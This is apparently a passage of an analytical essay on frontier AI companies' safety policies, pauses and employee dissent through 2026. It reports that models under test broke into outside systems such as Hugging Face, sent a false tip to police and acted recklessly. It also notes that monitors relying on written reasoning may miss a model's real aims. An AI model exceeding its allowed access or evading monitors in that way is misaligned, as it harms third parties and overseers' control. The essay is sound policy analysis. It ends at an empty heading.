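| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Only in an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | Do not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm | If a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are also being careful | None needed, because there is no general promise |

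Anthropic also changed its rules as they began to constrain it. In 2023 it promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, but it dropped that approach in March 2025. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. It first applied the ASL-3 safeguards to a model that month.

Anthropic's reason was that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological threat came from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. That may well be right. But Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people had believed the standard should stop even technical staff with authorised access. He considered this unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic seems to have fitted the rule to what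 it could achieve by the launch.

The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, says of such recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

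Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in two situations. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research had sped up dramatically for similar reasons. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risks are contained, and its own safeguards are worse. It has not promised to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, when a delay would hurt it most.

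A conditional promise can still be better than an unconditional one. In the invented race between companies A and B, if A promises to delay no matter what B does, B earns 10 by delaying and 12 by releasing, so it releases. If A instead promises to do whatever B does, B still earns 10 by delaying but only 6 by releasing, so it delays. This works only if A can see what B is doing and B believes that A will keep its word. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its two situations applies.

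### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's (2026) main reason was that some of the old requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. For example, the research institute RAND had concluded that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would act by the time such requirements applied, but governments moved slowly. The company also argued that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

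The tests were also less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

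Karnofsky gives a more troubling reason. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow its development, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but such pressure is a basic problem with self-regulation, because the company that runs the test is also the one harmed by a bad result. Anthropic reduced the pressure by making the consequences of a bad result less severe, which also means that the result has less influence on what the company does.

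Thomas writes that competition left Anthropic no choice, but Karnofsky says he had pushed for the change for about a year and was "affirmatively excited" about the new policy. He thought a unilateral pause would probably look like crying wolf. Anthropic gave up the rule before reaching a threshold that would have forced it to stop, although its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching one within two years.

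Fear of falling behind best explains the change. Anthropic says it must stay near the frontier to do useful safety research and influence policy, and it may believe this. But a company that cared only about revenue would also want to stay near the frontier, so outsiders cannot tell from the decision which motive was stronger.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. Anthropic probably benefited while the impression lasted. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined the company because it was known for some responsible practice.

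Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy, mainly because dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it closely. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also liked the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. But they feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra openness, and they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff to work on its safety goals.

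Under a new rule, both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models. The trustees could therefore refuse approval when competition is driving the decision. However, the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so it could remove this requirement without the trustees' agreement.

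The old policy did change how Anthropic worked. Karnofsky believes that without something very similar, the company would not have made its models so resistant to "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The work needed help from many departments that had other priorities, and some customers complained when filters blocked harmless requests. Anthropic accepted those burdens but abandoned the part of the policy that might have made it fall behind its competitors.

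### Similar clauses at other companies

In April 2025, OpenAI had added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders would therefore know if OpenAI used the clause, but OpenAI would judge whether the conditions were met. Thomas also writes that OpenAI responded to competition by spending less time on safety tests before releases, which it could do without using the clause.

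Google DeepMind made a similar change two months earlier. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on what other organisations did. Anthropic took a similar position a year later, but Google DeepMind drew much less criticism, perhaps because it had never made such a prominent promise to pause. The chief executives of both companies have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

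Meta's first framework, from 2025, already allowed for competitors, so Meta did not need to add an exception. Its test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival already offered a model with the same abilities, Meta could argue that its own model was not unique. Meta's 2026 framework is more detailed, so Meta isn't a simple case of a company loosening its rules. xAI is a clearer case, since its final framework left out the draft thresholds that Grok 4's test results had exceeded.

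These companies could legally change their old wording without outside permission. The four leading companies reached similar positions in different ways, which suggests that commercial pressure matters more here than the character of any one company.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In late February 2026, Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" give way.

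President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally apply to businesses with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic could afford to lose one contract, but the designation could also make military contractors stop using its models in their defence work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

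Anthropic's own limits best explain its refusal. The law did not require it to refuse, since the department was asking only for lawful uses, and accepting would have been better for business, at least in the short term. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the designation, although it said its contract had similar limits. Anthropic gained from the publicity, and its chatbot soon topped Apple's list of free apps in the United States. But it had to decide before it knew how the public would react, and the government's threats were severe.

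This is the clearest case of an AI company keeping a safety limit when doing so was very costly. Refusing one customer costs money, but unlike the pause, it doesn't stop a company from training its next model. A long pause might let competitors overtake the company permanently. The dispute also showed that a government can punish a company for being more careful than the law requires, a weakness of self-regulation that the usual criticism overlooks.

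### When models under test reached outside systems

In 2026, several companies' models got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Each company was responsible for containing its own models, so these incidents show how well the companies monitored themselves.

OpenAI learned of its attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, partly because its own monitoring was incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring had focused on the uses the company considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which models used tools. The public learned of the attack in the month it happened, but some staff had seen a warning sign two months earlier.

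Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September, all from cybersecurity tests that it had connected to the internet by mistake. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, it concluded that its models had behaved recklessly, although a more flattering explanation was available. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. Here too, outsiders (British government testers) reported a further case before the company did.

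Some of Anthropic's incidents took much longer to come out. In July one of its models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on 9 October and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

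Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* described an industry-wide risk. The disclosures came close together after the Hugging Face attack became public. Companies may have searched their records more carefully once they knew what to look for, or found it easier to admit a problem that a competitor had already admitted. Either way, publicity about one company's failure seems to have done more to prompt the other disclosures than any company's framework did.

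Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. By then both companies had cut their riskiest work off from the live internet. This is a fairly obvious precaution when testing models that can attack computers, but neither company adopted it in full until it had reported several incidents.

### OpenAI's pauses

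After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company did smaller tests.

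OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new precautions. Its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored model. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the activity. If the system works as planned, a person should step in within about an hour, whereas the attack on Hugging Face went on for about 60 hours. But the system has to detect the problem first, and it relies partly on the reasoning that models write down as they work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning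 does not always reveal a model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to reduce this risk.

OpenAI's own rules partly explain the August pause. In its Preparedness Framework, it had promised to stop developing a model that reached a critical level of capability. On 7 August it determined that its upcoming Astra models might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused much of the work on Astra but let some training and testing continue under its strictest security. OpenAI called the evidence preliminary. It did not present the pause as required by the framework, and wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond it.

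The attack therefore explains the pause better than the written rule does. OpenAI had just publicly harmed another company and was likely to face investigations, so it had legal and commercial reasons to show restraint. Its announcement did not mention the Safety and Security Committee, which suggests that managers made the decision. The legal requirements were narrower too. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its internal practices sometimes go further than the law requires.

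The August changes did not solve the problem. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it had again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause was shorter but broader than August's. It is somewhat better evidence of self-policing, because OpenAI stopped its most valuable work over what seems to have been a much smaller incident.

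Afterwards OpenAI removed live internet access from its frontier training. It built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and began to require one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so two pauses in three months had not stopped it from competing. Companies may have exaggerated how much they would lose by stopping for a few weeks.

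### "Not a safe AI company"

When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, disputed this on 18 November, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." It accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

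The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Some signers research AI safety, while others want AI to develop faster. They probably signed for different reasons, so the number of signatures shows little about which criticism persuaded them.

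Anthropic has usually done best in audits of safety promises, but this does not refute the statement, because the audits compare companies with each other and the most careful company in a dangerous industry may still be unsafe. The statement also makes the same point about Anthropic's strategy as the company's own February policy. A company that will not stop unless its competitors do is relying on them, or on governments, to keep the risk low.

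Amodei gave the fullest version of Anthropic's defence in his essay twelve days later. He argued that a leading company can move the rest of the industry towards safer practices, because rivals copy whatever attracts recruits and customers. He conceded that being ahead also speeds up the field and that Anthropic had "made many mistakes," but wrote that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The Pentagon dispute supports that last claim. The February rewrite is harder to reconcile with his argument, since Anthropic was the first company to publish this kind of framework and then gave its rivals an example of how to weaken one.

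### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

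Other forecasters think the delay will have a much smaller effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods while they wait and use the results when training starts. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

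Anthropic said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Six weeks may be useful for that even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. The delay may also cost Anthropic sales if its next product comes out later. But the estimate is a strong reason not to call the delay a six-week slowdown in AI progress.

Under another measure in the essay, Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. This partly answers the charge that it is racing to build self-improving AI. Lifland estimates that keeping to this rule while AI research was speeding up would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait could matter more than the one-time delay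 to the training run, because it applies to each new model and its effects can accumulate. But Anthropic can end the experiment whenever it likes, and the wait will slow its research most when a new model would be most useful for that research.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. These steps are harder to dismiss as publicity than the delay alone, because they take people and products away from the business.

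Neither the law nor Anthropic's published policy required the delay. The policy requires one only in the two situations involving highly capable models. Anthropic does say in the policy that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, wording it clarified in April after criticism of its February rewrite. Publicity probably played some part. Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown in September and would have looked inconsistent if his own company had done nothing. The announcement also came less than two weeks after the critical statement. Still, Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and new investors seldom welcome product delays. Its managers' concern about safety is a plausible explanation, and perhaps the best one.

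Karnofsky had written in February that he did not expect any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. He was strictly right, although both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026. OpenAI did so after its models had escaped, and Anthropic did so under a standard it had only recently set for itself. Anthropic has not said what evidence of better security and alignment would be enough to begin training, so if it starts in January, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it has met the new standard or has simply waited as long as it was willing to.

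## Resignations and internal dissent from 2020 to 2026

Some Anthropic employees can tell whether the company is ready to train its next model, though outsiders may not be able to. Staff who think their company is being careless can argue internally, sign a public letter or resign. OpenAI has had the most public departures since 2020, but the first prominent case was at Google.

### Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social harms of AI. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she wrote with several colleagues in 2020, argued that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. She offered to remove her name if Google met conditions such as telling her who had reviewed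 the paper, and said that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. She also complained to an internal mailing list about Google's diversity efforts, telling colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference."

Google ended Timnit Gebru's employment immediately in early December 2020, while she was on holiday. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that a paper she had co-written "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored relevant work. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the way her exit had made some staff doubt their place at the company. In February 2021 Google promised new procedures for sensitive departures. The same day, it fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, for moving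 files outside the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Gebru later founded an independent research institute.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google on much friendlier terms in May 2023. He had worked there for a decade and said he left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google." He added that Google had acted very responsibly. Dean thanked him and said Google remained committed to a responsible approach.

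Staff at Google DeepMind have mostly protested collectively and about military work. In May 2024 about 200 of them, or roughly 5%, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. Time reported three months later that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons.

### The group that founded Anthropic

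Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its vice president of safety and policy, left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with five former colleagues. They published no letter of protest. In later interviews, Dario Amodei denied the common story that they had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said the group had wanted a company that took safety seriously as it built larger models. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision."

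Sam Altman publicly thanked Dario Amodei and said he looked forward to working with the new company. The founders took a risk by leaving senior jobs at the leading laboratory for a start-up with no product, but at Anthropic's offering price each founder's ordinary shares were worth about $20 billion before any gifts to charity. Their departure also gave OpenAI its closest competitor and has probably changed the industry more than any other resignation described here.

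### Sutskever and Leike

In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, had helped to dismiss Altman six months earlier and then supported his return. When Sutskever left after almost a decade, he criticised nobody and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial." The next month he founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence.

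Jan Leike, the head of alignment, at first posted only "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). Three days later he gave his reasons, writing that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" in recent years (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled to get computing power (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). The year before, OpenAI had promised his team's research a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

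Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team anyway. On 28 May, Leike announced that he had joined Anthropic to continue his research. The same day, OpenAI's board set up a new safety committee that included Altman. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter now chairs it.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, quit in April 2024 after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI." He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He believed this would cost him about $1.7 million in equity, which he estimated was around 85% of his family's wealth.

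OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that vested over time and entitled them to a share of its profits. When employees left, OpenAI sent them a letter saying they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep the units that had already vested. The release contained a non-disparagement agreement with no end date and a clause forbidding them to mention that the agreement existed. OpenAI gave at least some people only seven days to sign.

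The terms stayed hidden for so long because the secrecy clause barred employees who signed from revealing them, and those who refused to sign could expect to lose a large part of their savings. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the contracts in Vox on 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and that this was "one of the few times I've been genuinely embarrassed running openai." Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that contained the provision and Altman's signature. He may have signed without reading closely, but the threat was in the company's founding papers.

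The documents also let OpenAI exclude former employees from its organised share sales. OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so these sales were almost the only way to turn the units into cash. OpenAI could have kept its promise never to cancel a critic's equity while leaving the critic almost no way to sell it.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their vested units. It released them from the non-disparagement agreement unless the agreement bound both sides, and removed the terms from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity after all. In July whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to report.

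Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024, after a critic raised it online. He wrote that the practice conflicted with the company's mission, and that people who had signed such terms could now disclose that they had and could criticise Anthropic on safety.

Meta has taken a harder line. In March 2025 it persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her memoir, under a non-disparagement agreement she signed after Facebook dismissed her in 2017. Meta called the book out of date and partly false. Her complaints were mainly about executives' behaviour and the company's dealings with China rather than AI safety, but a Meta researcher thinking of speaking out would surely have noticed the ruling.

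### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter calling for "a right to warn about artificial intelligence." Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were current or former Google DeepMind employees (Robins-Early, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*). Six of the OpenAI signatories, including all four current employees, signed anonymously. Kokotajlo signed under his own name.

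Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that governments did not yet oversee AI companies effectively, which left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking outside their companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws helped little because they mostly protect people who report a crime, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

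The letter asked AI companies to adopt four principles:

1. They should not use contracts that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have earned.
2. They should let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. They should allow staff to criticise the company publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. They should not retaliate against someone who makes confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

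OpenAI had already met most of the first principle by withdrawing its exit contracts. It pointed to its anonymous hotline and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, but neither it nor Google DeepMind adopted the four principles as a set. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, made part of the second principle law. Large developers must give staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, and may not retaliate against employees who work on catastrophic risks and report a serious danger to the authorities. The law does not protect employees who take their concerns to a newspaper, so following the fourth principle is still voluntary.

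### Later departures in 2024

More of OpenAI's safety staff left over the summer. Kokotajlo, who had called the race to AGI "reckless," told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people at OpenAI had once worked on AGI's risks and only about 16 remained. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems."

Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world were ready for AGI, left in October 2024. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the team he led as working on policies to help both the company and society. Brundage said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready," and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. His main complaint was that the company restricted what he could publish, and he wanted more independence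 than an employee could have.

OpenAI wished Brundage well and offered to support his later work, but it disbanded his team. He later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, left the month after Brundage did. He announced his departure in January 2025 and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble (Fortune, 2025).

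### Sharma and Hitzig

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February 2026. He had joined in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it early in 2025. According to Futurism, his work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and research on why chatbots flatter their users. In a two-page letter, he wrote that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises, including AI.

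In his letter, which VKTR printed in full, he wrote that he had often seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions," and that people at the company constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most." He said he had seen the same thing in himself and in society, but he made no specific accusation against Anthropic. He also praised his colleagues. He planned to write and perhaps study poetry. Anthropic did not respond to Gizmodo before it published its story.

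About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Sharma may have known the change was coming, since it had been under discussion for about a year, but his letter does not mention it. Other departures from Anthropic at the time had less to do with dissent. VKTR reports that two researchers left to start something new and that a third, Dylan Scandinaro, left to become OpenAI's head of preparedness.

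Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned the same week and explained why in The New York Times. OpenAI was starting to test advertisements in ChatGPT, which Altman had once dismissed as a "last resort," according to Tangermann in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. People tell a chatbot about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, and Hitzig wrote that advertising built on those conversations had "a potential for manipulating users," though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself. She feared that OpenAI would begin with good rules and then weaken them for revenue, as she thought Facebook had done.

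OpenAI had announced in January that it would label the advertisements clearly, never sell users' conversations, and keep advertisers from influencing ChatGPT's answers, according to Fortune (2026). It then went ahead with the test. Hitzig mainly questioned whether OpenAI would keep these promises once advertising revenue mattered to the company, and she wanted independent oversight of how it used people's data.

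KFGO lists a third case at OpenAI that week, the firing of a senior safety executive who had opposed the company's plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The two sides disagree about the reason. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she called "absolutely false."

### xAI and Meta

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that two co-founders of xAI also left that February, by which time half of the original twelve had gone. Both men thanked Elon Musk, and neither publicly raised a concern about safety. Musk said that reorganising the company had meant parting with some people. Former employees speaking anonymously were much harsher, and one told The Verge that "safety is a dead org at xAI."

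A smaller case a year earlier suggests why xAI's staff might prefer to stay anonymous. Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer, posted a personal ranking of AI models for programming that put xAI's unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. By his account, xAI said the post revealed confidential information and told him to delete it or lose his job. He resigned. The post didn't mention safety, and Musk had already talked publicly about Grok 3.

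The best-known dissenter to leave Meta was Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, who announced in November 2025 that he would start his own company. His dispute with Meta was about research strategy. He believed that large language models would never lead to human-level intelligence and that Meta was concentrating on them too heavily. LeCun has long been sceptical of warnings about extinction, and he said Meta would be a partner of the new company. Meta's safety staff have been quieter than OpenAI's. They may be more content, fewer of them may have joined to work on extreme risks, or they may expect Meta to enforce its contracts.

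### Protests over military work

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided." They urged their companies not to loosen limits on military use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI made its agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Within days, after criticism from staff and the public, it added stronger wording against surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that the company had rushed.

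Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March 2026 over the company's deal with the Pentagon. She said she was acting on "principle," according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). She wrote that surveillance without a judge's approval and weapons that kill without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got." OpenAI replied that its contract ruled out both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her complaint was partly that the company had moved too fast, which it had already more or less conceded.

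### "Pacing the Frontier"

A broader employee letter, with signers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. That evening, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list then had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, and by September it had more than 1,300.

The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They argued that competitive pressure kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace AI development deliberately. The signers included chief executives and chief scientists as well as ordinary staff, according to The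 Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

The letter was easy to sign because it did not ask any company to slow down immediately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of the signers and said they did not want a pause, only the option of one. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, accused the signers of "softpedaling." In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, judged the wording deliberately vague and approved, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signers.

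He also reproduces a count from the day the letter came out by the researcher Andrew Trask, who used LinkedIn to estimate how many people each company employed.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Meta's signers included its chief scientist and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who is one of the people meant to receive staff complaints under Meta's safety framework. Mowshowitz found xAI's absence conspicuous.

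It is hard to call this dissent in the usual sense, because staff and managers were jointly asking the government to solve a problem they said no company could solve alone. Dario Amodei signed it, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers risked little, unlike Kokotajlo, though a fifth to a quarter of them still hid their names.

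The employees' letter got considerable support from the industry but less from the government. At the end of September, AI executives met President Trump and signed a non-binding promise to adopt more safety measures. The promise fell far short of the international effort the employees had asked for, and Sizov describes it as apparently written in a hurry.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He had worked in the industry for three years, the last four months at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).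 Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

Coxon left the industry two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation," although he still owned equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what it would do later, saying that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. Coxon did not think private companies should decide alone whether to build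 such systems.

Neither company immediately replied to Huamani's request for comment, but senior Anthropic staff gave their own views. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He later clarified that he considered current models low-risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Anthropic does not seem to have punished either of them.

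Within days Amodei published his first plan for slowing the industry down. Coxon's posts probably affected the timing, though Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July and may have intended to write something anyway. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters on the day Coxon's posts spread that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

### David Robinson

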